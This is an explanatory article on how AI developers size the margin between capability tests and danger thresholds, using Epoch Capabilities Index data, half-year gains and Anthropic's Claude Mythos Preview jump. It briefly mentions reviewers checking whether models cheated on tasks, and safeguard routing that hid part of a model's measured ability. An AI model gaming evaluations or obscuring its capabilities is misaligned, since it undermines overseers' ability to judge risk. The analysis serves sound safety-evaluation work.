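# Sizing an AI capability-growth allowance: average growth or the largest plausible jump

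## What a capability-growth allowance is for

AI developers periodically test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. These abilities can grow between tests. A capability-growth allowance is the margin a developer keeps to cover that growth, so that stronger safeguards take effect before a model reaches the level that requires them. People disagree about whether the allowance should cover the growth that usually occurs between tests or the largest growth that could plausibly occur, which can be much larger.

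### Why testing is periodic

Continuous testing would remove most of the problem, but thorough assessments are slow. The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first issued in September 2023 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives several reasons why continuous testing is difficult. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model halfway through training takes effort, and a serious test will probably require fine-tuning (a further, narrower round of training) first. The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that should in theory take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated.

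The assessment interval is the time, or the amount of further development, between two full capability assessments. It varies by company. Among the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and Microsoft promises a first-stage check at least every six months.

A shorter interval between tests leaves less growth for the allowance to cover, but it can make the tests less thorough. Anthropic lengthened one of its intervals from three months to six in October 2024. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's explanation that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The post describes six months as acceptable for the time being, but predicts that a reassuring result from some months earlier will be much less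 reliable once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster.

### The threshold and the trigger point

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards must already be in place. Developers mostly describe these levels in words. One of Anthropic's, as quoted by METR, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a developer waits until a test shows that a model is above the threshold, it will add the safeguards too late.

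Developers therefore act earlier, at a trigger point, which is the threshold minus the allowance. A score at or above the trigger point sets off the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "alert thresholds" that do this job. The company sets them "marginally earlier" than its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment. Crossing one starts a risk analysis and a response plan, and most such plans centre on safeguards. (The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, uses "trigger points" in another sense, for the moments in development at which a company runs lighter tests.)

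Suppose the threshold is 100 points on some scale and the allowance is 5, so the trigger point is 95. A model scores 94, so no safeguards come on, and nobody runs another full assessment until the interval ends. If the model gains 4 points by then, it reaches 98, and the next assessment catches it before it crosses the threshold. If it gains 9, it reaches 103 and crosses the threshold without safeguards.

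A gain is the rise in measured capability over one assessment interval. The most exposed model is just under the trigger point, and it is safe only if the gain is no larger than the allowance. A gain larger than the allowance is a miss, meaning that the allowance would have been too small for a model close to the trigger point. A miss can occur without any model crossing the threshold. For example, a gain of 9 from a starting point of 80 leads only to 89.

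Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a proxy for capability that adjusts training compute for better algorithms. The company aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer", so if a model would reach the threshold at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger at 10. A model tested at 9.9 units without triggering them would be tested again at just under 40, still a third short of 60. Anthropic wanted this slack so that training could safely continue during evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its first version of May 2024, used sixfold for both the interval and the buffer, which leaves no such slack.

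Putting the interval and the buffer in the same unit can make both schemes look more reliable than they are, because dangerous ability does not necessarily rise smoothly with effective compute. A fourfold increase in effective compute may bring a small improvement one time and a large one the next, and a developer who measures capability directly does not know the next gain in advance. The right size for the allowance then depends on the statistical distribution of gains.

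A growth allowance covers ability that a model or its successor gains after the day of the test. A developer may also want room below the threshold for other reasons. Test scores contain error. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, which is why OpenAI, in a passage that METR quotes, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. Safeguards also take time to build and install. Each of these needs its own margin, based on its own evidence, because a single buffer makes it hard to tell whether the part meant for growth is large enough.

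### Five gains and four ways to summarise them

An invented record has five gains of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 points. The last is a jump, meaning a gain far above the previous trend.

The mean gain is 25 divided by 5, or 5 points. An allowance of 5 covers four of the five gains but falls 8 points short of the fifth, the jump. The jump itself raised the mean, so a developer who set the allowance just before it would have averaged 2, 3, 3 and 4, chosen 3, and fallen 10 points short. The median, the middle value when the gains are in order, is 3 with or without the jump.

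An upper percentile is a value that gains are expected to stay below with a stated probability. A developer who sets the allowance at the 95th percentile accepts that the gain will exceed it in about one interval in twenty. Five gains are too few to estimate that percentile. A common spreadsheet formula interpolates linearly between the two largest gains, 4 and 13, and returns 11.2, but the record supports that figure no better than 6 or 20. A usable estimate requires a longer record or an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

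"Worst case" can mean the largest gain in the record, which is 13, or the largest plausible gain, which may well be higher. It was higher before the jump, when the largest gain in the record was 4.

| Allowance | Size in points | Trigger point, if the threshold is 100 | Gains covered | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3 | 97 | 3 of 5 | 10 |
| Mean | 5 | 95 | 4 of 5 | 8 |
| 95th percentile, by interpolation | 11.2 | 88.8 | 4 of 5 | 1.8 |
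| Largest gain in the record | 13 | 87 | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Further down the table, the shortfalls shrink and the trigger point moves away from the threshold. The drawback is an early trigger, which means that safeguards are set off before the capability that calls for them has arrived. With a trigger point of 87 and ordinary gains of 3 points per interval, a model would carry the extra safeguards for more than four intervals before it reached 100.

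The importance of the choice depends on the distribution's tail, which holds the rare large values. If the five gains had been 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the mean would again be 5 and the largest gain 6, so the choice would matter little. A distribution is fat-tailed when very large values are far more common than under a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under a normal distribution, values more than four standard deviations above the mean are about 700 times rarer than values more than two above it. Under a power law, a common fat-tailed form, each doubling in size divides the frequency by the same factor, which can be as small as four.

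The first four invented gains have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a gain of 13 is about twelve standard deviations above the mean. A normal curve fitted to those four would have made the fifth seem impossible. Such surprises do occur in other fields. *Taming Black Swans* (Downey, 2023) presents evidence of long tails, another term for fat tails, in earthquakes, asteroids and stock market crashes. But one large value in five does not prove that a tail is fat, because it might come from a single change of training method or a measurement fault.

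### Two positions on the size of the allowance

One view is that the allowance should match expected growth. Extra safeguards burden the people who use and build a model, and a larger allowance imposes them on models that do not need them. In the invented record, a 13-point allowance would require safeguards for a model that scores 88, yet only one of the five gains would have taken it past 100. With the other four gains, the safeguards would have been unnecessary, at least for that interval.

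The principle of proportionality supports setting the allowance at average growth. Google DeepMind wants mitigations to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation", and the European Commission's chapter likewise ties the assessment and mitigation of risks to their size. Neither text says that an allowance should equal average growth. That is an inference from proportionality, and it also depends on a developer being able to revise the allowance as growth changes. Google DeepMind allows for such revision, saying that it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

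The opposing view is that the allowance should cover the largest plausible gain, because the harm from a late trigger may be impossible to undo. After an early trigger, a developer can look more closely, find that the model is still far from the threshold and reset the trigger point. Anthropic's 2023 policy included this procedure for evaluations that proved "overly conservative". But if thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) before stronger security is in place, the developer cannot recover the copy. If a model was found to have passed the next danger level during training, the same policy called for the company to lock down the weights immediately and decide whether to delete them, which helps only while the company holds the only copy. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) also lists the reversibility of a deployment among the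 factors that affect when a developer needs to test.

Defenders of the wider margin can cite the precautionary principle, which the European Commission's chapter invokes particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. They can also cite the AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans*, which argues that when a distribution has long tails, rare extreme events can dominate the total expected harm, so a rule built around the typical event may leave out most of that harm. Revising the allowance when growth speeds up does not help with the first jump, because the revision comes afterwards.

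Both views have a weakness. Expected growth is an average, so actual gains will exceed it fairly often, and anyone who uses it has to explain why that is tolerable near a dangerous threshold. The "largest plausible gain" has no clear upper limit, because one can always imagine a bigger jump, and a wide enough allowance would put every new model under the strictest safeguards. Something close to this can happen without a numerical allowance. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

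Knowing how harmful a miss is relative to an early trigger would narrow the disagreement. So would knowing how past capability gains are distributed, since expected growth and the largest plausible gain are close together unless the distribution has a fat tail.

### The scales

Developers describe capability thresholds in words but measure gains in numbers, so they need to choose a scale and judge where on it the threshold falls. Most of the usable data on gains comes from three scales, all of which measure general or technical ability as a proxy for the dangerous capability itself.

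The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI produces the index and requires at least four benchmark results per model. It set the units arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

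A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR gives AI systems more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, estimates how long each takes a human expert, and finds where a fitted curve of success against task length crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. At roughly that length, success varied by task, with GPT-5 always succeeding on about a third, always failing on another third and getting mixed results on the rest. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

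Anthropic's 2023 policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. Increases in effective compute multiply. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three times the compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms produce a ninefold increase, and doubling that rate of progress produces an 81-fold increase (nine times nine) rather than 18-fold.

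Time horizons also grow by multiplication. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, so a fixed number of minutes makes a poor allowance. A rise from 5 minutes to 10 and a rise from 4 hours to 8 are both one doubling, but the first adds 5 minutes and the second adds 240. An average in minutes would depend almost entirely on the latest models, whereas a logarithmic scale counts both rises equally. The gain in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new horizon to the old, so a rise from 30 minutes to 4 hours, a factor of eight, is three doublings. If the threshold were a horizon of 16 hours and the allowance were two doublings, the trigger point would be 4 hours.

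The ECI needs no such conversion, because equal distances on it already represent equal progress. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was new. If the invented gains were ECI points, at that rate the mean allowance of 5 would cover one doubling, while the jump of 13 would be about 2.6 doublings, or a sixfold increase. A model that started just below the trigger point and made that jump would finish the interval with a time horizon about three times as long as the one at the threshold.

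## Building the record of past gains

An average, a percentile and a maximum all summarise a list of past gains, so the developer needs the list first. To build it, the developer has to decide which scale to use, whose models to count, whether to measure gains from one model to the next or over fixed periods, how to date the models, and whether to track general ability or a single field. None of these choices has an obviously correct answer. Depending on the choices made, the largest gain in the same public data ranges from 1.5 to 3.1 times the mean.

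### The scale

Effective compute suits a developer that already uses it to schedule tests, but outsiders cannot estimate it well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, but across three families of models, plausible values ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. An allowance measured in effective compute would be just as uncertain if it relied on public data.

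Time horizons are easier to interpret, but the public series has gaps. METR does not promise to cover every leading model, and its May 2026 update listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a figure. METR can also publish results long after it starts measuring.

The ECI is the best public source for a record of gains because it covers far more models, runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the summer of 2026, and has units of equal size. It also agrees fairly well with time horizons. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit) between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon.

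Still, the record of past gains can depend on the scale used. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found that three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, rose at a constant rate. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

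### How Epoch AI estimates the index

The ECI relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model has a capability C, a benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, the model should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In one example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model whose capability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

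Epoch AI estimates all of these values together by fitting them to results from 41 benchmarks, the number given in its *Overview*. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second test is harder. The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so the method does not force scores to rise over time.

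The scores below date from 1 September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation announced a move to a Bayesian version of the index in November 2026, partly to estimate uncertainty better. Repeating the arithmetic with newer data may give somewhat different numbers.

### Half-year gains at the frontier

For a developer that runs full assessments every six months, a natural record is the highest score among all publicly released models on each 1 January and 1 July. The scores and intervals in this table come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI did not publish the gains, which are calculated from those scores.

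| Date | Best released model | ECI | 90% interval | Gain over the half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 | |
| 1 January 2024 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 | 0 |
| 1 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | none, because it anchors the scale | 3.81 |
| 1 January 2025 | o1 | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 | 12.67 |
| 1 July 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 145.97 to 151.30 | 4.84 |
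| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 153.04 to 157.24 | 7.56 |
| 1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | 7.41 |

The mean gain is 6.05 points. The largest gain, 12.67 points, is about 2.1 times the mean and occurred in the second half of 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

The mean depends only on the first and last scores and the number of periods between them, but the largest gain also depends on which period each release in between falls in. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. Had it done so on 2 January instead, the gain for that half-year would have been 6.64 and the next 10.87, so a 16-day delay would have cut the largest gain by almost two points. Starting the half-years on 1 April and 1 October gives a largest gain of 10.13. The largest gain over any six months was 13.87, from mid-June to mid-December 2024.

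A developer who wants to find the largest past gain should measure gains from every possible starting date. But the extra measurement windows overlap, so they add no independent evidence about how often large gains occur.

### One developer or the whole frontier

The frontier record tracks the best public model from any developer. A single developer's gains can be quite different from the frontier's, because a developer can fall behind and catch up. In the second half of 2024, the frontier rose by 12.67 points, while Anthropic's best score rose by only 4.29. Anthropic began 2026 about five points behind the leader, then gained 12.51 points in six months while the frontier gained 7.41.

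Since an allowance protects against growth in the developer's own models, the developer's own record is more relevant than the frontier's. But it leaves out the effect of methods that competitors have found and the developer is about to adopt. Anthropic's largest gain between successive models, 7.51 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a few months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. A developer that is behind has good reason to look at the frontier's record as well, because it could make some of those gains by catching up.

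### From model to model or from date to date

A developer that tests each new model before release needs to know how much each model improves on the last, regardless of the time between them. The next table shows these gains for OpenAI, including only models that scored higher than all its earlier ones. Where OpenAI released two models on the same day, the table includes only the higher-scoring one. The gains are again calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

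| OpenAI model | Release | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o, updated | August 2024 | 129.05 | 0.25 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 7.59 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 4.39 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
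| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 4.78 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 |

The mean is 2.73 and the largest gain is 7.59, or 2.8 times the mean. Minor updates explain part of that higher ratio, because each counts as a full gain and lowers the mean. Leaving out the three models that added less than half a point (the updated GPT-4o, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro) raises the mean to 3.55 and the largest gain to 7.84, which reduces the ratio to 2.2. The result therefore depends on which releases the developer counts as new models.

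Using this record with a six-month testing schedule would be a mistake. The two largest gains came one after the other within about three months and together added 13.62 points. An allowance of 7.59 points would have covered either gain but not both. The period over which gains are measured needs to match the interval between assessments.

| Record | Number of gains | Mean | Largest | Largest divided by mean |
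|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, by half-year | 6 | 6.05 | 12.67 | 2.1 |
| Frontier, by record-setting model | 17 | 2.13 | 6.64 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI, by half-year | 6 | 5.92 | 13.87 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI, by model | 13 | 2.73 | 7.59 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic, by half-year from January 2024 | 5 | 8.28 | 12.51 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, by model | 13 | 3.31 | 7.51 | 2.3 |

The ratio in the last column shows how much the choice between the mean and the largest gain matters. An allowance based on the largest gain is only 1.5 times the one based on the mean when both use Anthropic's half-year record, but three times as large when they use the frontier's model-by-model record.

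### Release dates and unreleased models

Some of the dangers that thresholds address, such as the theft of a model's weights, begin before release, so a developer should date each of its models by the day it first became usable inside the company. Outsiders know only the release date, so a model that a company held back for months enters the public record months late.

Some models never enter the record of past gains. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Epoch AI's September data have no score for it or for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Even a released model can be hard to measure when its safeguards interfere with the test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, found that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the firm's index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Most were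 science questions, and the firm counted Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Blended scores like this could hide growth in the fields that developers consider dangerous.

A developer can fill these gaps for its own models, but it should not simply add internal scores to the public series. Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's account of the index, says that internal and public scores are not directly comparable because the underlying data overlap so little. Subtracting a public score from an internal one could therefore count the change of scale as part of the gain.

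### General ability or one dangerous field

The ECI is only a proxy for any particular danger, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A gain concentrated in one field may barely change the ECI.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber ability, on the same scale as the general one. A developer worried about cyberattacks could build its record from the cyber index, but none of the three covers biology. A field index requires only two benchmarks, compared with four for the general ECI, so its scores can rest on less evidence. The narrower record is more relevant but probably noisier, so it seems sensible to build both records and investigate any large disagreement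 between them.

Even when general ability rises steadily, success on a single dangerous task can rise very suddenly. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 160 on the ECI scale, and a model gains 6 points per interval, close to the frontier's mean gain per half-year. The next table applies Epoch AI's formula with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and an invented slope of 0.5. The invented slope is higher because a single task may have a steeper curve than a benchmark, which averages over tasks of varied difficulty.

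| ECI | Success rate, slope 0.21 | Success rate, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 151 | 13% | 1% |
| 157 | 35% | 18% |
| 163 | 65% | 82% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |

With the steeper slope, the same 6-point gain adds 1 percentage point to the success rate at the start and 64 points in the middle. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see almost no change for two assessments and then a large jump, even though the index rose at a constant rate.

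This affects where the trigger point has to be. Suppose the developer considers a 20% success rate dangerous. The steeper curve reaches that rate at an ECI of about 157.2. An allowance equal to the mean half-year gain puts the trigger point near 151.2, where the model succeeds about 1% of the time. An allowance of 12.67 puts it near 144.6, where the model succeeds about once in 2,250 attempts. Few tests could detect such a low success rate, so the developer would have to rely on a general index, or on easier tasks that lead up to the dangerous one.

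Real dangerous tasks may not follow a logistic curve, and nobody can measure a task's slope until some models begin to succeed at it. But success rates do rise fairly steeply on ordinary benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano scores 138.81 on the ECI and solves 8% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini scores only about 3 points higher on the ECI but solves 19%.

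### Errors in the record

A gain is the difference between two estimates, so it contains the error in both. If those errors are independent, the frontier's gain of 7.56 points in late 2025 and the gain of 7.41 that followed each have a 90% range of roughly 4 to 11. The 3.81-point gain of early 2024 has a wider range, from zero to about 9, because GPT-4's score is so uncertain. The largest gain has a narrower range, about 11 to 14 points, partly because Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at exactly 130.

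The errors in two models' scores are unlikely to be fully independent when the models have taken many of the same tests. The Bayesian version of the index allows a better calculation because it generates thousands of plausible sets of scores. A developer can subtract one model's score from the other's within each set and take the range of the differences.

An error in one score also affects two gains in opposite directions. If o3-pro's score is 2 points too high, the gain before it is 2 points too large and the gain after it is 2 points too small. The mean gain barely changes, but the gains look more uneven than they were, which tends to exaggerate the largest. Ho and colleagues found a related problem when they tested their method for detecting a sudden acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive in 38% of cases on average.

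Past scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used an earlier edition, in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, almost a point more than in the September 2026 data. The news site ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro when Fable 5 first took the lead, and both were more than a point higher by September. A developer should save a copy of the data behind its allowance and recalculate every gain from a single edition, because mixing editions can create false gains.

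Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to 100%, add to the uncertainty in the newest scores. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty of 145.4, a model at 165 should score 98.4% and a model at 170 99.4%. A 5-point difference in capability would change the benchmark score by only one percentage point, which a few faulty questions could hide. Very hard new benchmarks are of limited help, because few models do well enough on them to show how difficult they are. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than twice as wide as the one for o1, though narrower than the one for GPT-4.

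Test conditions can bias the gains downward as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens, or chunks of text, a model could process per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Newer models made better use of the larger budget, so the small one hid part of their improvement. A record that uses the same small budget throughout may therefore understate recent growth, even though its test conditions are consistent. AISI's remedy is to test each model at several budgets and report the whole curve.

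The record covers only three years and contains six half-year gains, and more careful measurement would not lengthen it. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021, but its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The six gains come from two different periods. The first two, from before reasoning models, average 1.9 points, and the other four average 8.1. Anyone estimating future growth has to decide whether to count the first two gains or use only the last four.

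## How large the jumps have been and whether the tail is fat

One half-year gain in the public record, from the second half of 2024, is about twice the mean. A second possible jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The public series has no score for that model because only selected partners could use it. But Anthropic measured how far the model departed from the company's own trend, then compared four later models with the same trend. This makes it the best-documented jump so far.

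### Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore restricted access to organisations that maintain important software.

Anthropic used its internal version of the ECI to test whether progress had sped up. It kept only those of its models that had set a new high, chose one as a breakpoint, fitted a straight line on each side and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that the pace had doubled. Anthropic tried each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

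Most of that spread comes from how long a period the later line covers. If the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it is placed at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, because a similar rise is divided by two months instead of four and a half. A slope ratio is a poor guide to the size of an allowance because the same jump gives a larger ratio when it is divided by a shorter period.

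A more useful measure of a jump is its distance above the earlier trend line. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview sat about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months of ordinary progress. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, sat about 1.0 point above the line, within the trend's error bars. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker of the two models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

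Over a six-month assessment interval, that line predicts a gain of 6.8 points. A model that started the interval on the line and finished where Mythos Preview did would have gained 12.6, so an allowance equal to average growth would have been 5.8 points too small. The frontier's largest half-year gain in the public ECI table was almost the same size, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Over a shorter interval, the jump is larger relative to the predicted gain. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in two months, compared with a predicted 2.3.

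These figures are rough. Most benchmarks in the index are too easy to measure Mythos Preview's capability precisely. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the score. But the slope ratio stayed fairly stable when the company removed whole families of benchmarks or groups of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives Mythos Preview a score of 158.91 (95% interval 156.19 to 162.84). At the low end of that interval, about half of the 5.8-point departure would remain.

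#### A step or a faster trend

A jump can be a single step, after which growth returns to its old rate, or the start of a faster trend. An allowance based on average growth fails once if the jump is a single step, but keeps failing under a faster trend until the developer revises it.

Mythos 5 gave the first evidence on whether growth stayed faster after Mythos Preview's jump. It scored 161.29, up 2.4 points from Mythos Preview nine weeks earlier, compared with the 2.3 points expected from the earlier trend. Anthropic concluded that its models were improving at the same rate as they had since Claude 3 Opus, but from the higher level Mythos Preview had reached. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", although the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

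That conclusion is plausible but weaker than it sounds. At 67.4 points a year, the steepest of Anthropic's slopes, Mythos 5 would have scored about 170.5, far above the top of its 95% interval (165.39). At 28.8 points a year, it would have scored about 163.9, well inside the interval. The June result is therefore strong evidence against a fourfold acceleration but little evidence for or against a doubling.

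Anthropic's smaller Opus models followed the old line for longer. In May, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 155.5 on a reduced set of 11 evaluations, on which Opus 4.7 scored 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3. Claude Opus 5 followed in July with 162.1, level with Mythos 5 and the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive". A customer who used only Opus models would have seen the jump arrive three months late, as a rise of six or seven points between May and July. (The two scores come from different editions of the index, so the size of that rise is approximate.)

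#### What Anthropic said about the cause

Anthropic examined whether AI systems had sped up its research, because its policy sets a threshold for that. It concluded that they had not doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances, who said they had not had significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the claim it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the research were commercially sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

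Anthropic also argued that any speed-up before April would have come from older models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments, and the company calculated that the model less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Anthropic looked into several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution and found them overstated.

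*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the next model's system card, attributes the jump to Mythos Preview's larger size. That is compatible with the human research explanation, since researchers may have learned how to make a larger model worth training. Either would produce a jump, but neither gives much reason to expect that the next one will be no larger.

#### How the jump looks against the whole frontier

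Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but was closer to the trend for all developers. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, used Epoch AI's code and Anthropic's published benchmark results to estimate the model's score on the public ECI. The central estimate was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The lead rose to two months when it replaced a discredited coding benchmark with a better one and added a few others. The analysis estimated a lead of five to seven months on Anthropic's index and against Anthropic's models.

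Part of the jump was therefore probably catching up, as with the large gains Anthropic made after a period behind the leader. Anthropic's safety team still has to allow for the whole jump, because its allowance has to cover the company's own growth. The smaller figure is more relevant to a government or an insurer that cares about what the best available model can do.

The size of the jump also depends on how models are dated. *How good is Mythos?* notes that it dated other models by general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, so the model might have been on trend if Anthropic had released it a few months later. Dating it by internal use would put it further above the trend, because Anthropic's staff had an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, when the trend line was about 1.6 points lower. The February date is the right one for Anthropic's own record,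 provided the company dates its earlier models the same way.

### Cyber ability

Anthropic's strongest claims about Mythos Preview were about cyberattacks. The published estimates disagree more about cyberattack ability than about general ability. The estimates also cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared both models with the trend since early 2025. *How good is Mythos?* took the benchmarks one at a time and then pooled them. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws by triggering a crash, and Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests whether it can write rules that detect attacks. AISI, which tests models on hacking challenges and simulated networks, drew its own trend lines.

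| Evidence | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | About 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13) | 2 to 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5) |
| AISI's fitted trends | Above | Above |
| CyberGym | On trend, at 83.1% | Slightly lower, at 81.8% |
| CTI-REALM | On trend | |
| Pooled estimate in *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 months ahead | 1.36 months ahead |

Much of the disagreement arises because testers had different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had only an early version, while partners received a much stronger one in April. Epoch AI lists the CTI-REALM score under the early version. *How good is Mythos?* reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower, the harder of AISI's two simulated networks. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

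CyberGym was also close to its ceiling, although the blog analysis treated it as unsaturated and as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI judged it essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of its flaws have descriptions too vague to work from, and Anthropic dropped it in July for the same reason. Newer benchmarks, which were not available for the earlier analysis, require a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) and showed a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CTI-REALM is further limited as evidence about attackers because it measures defence, unlike every other benchmark in the index.

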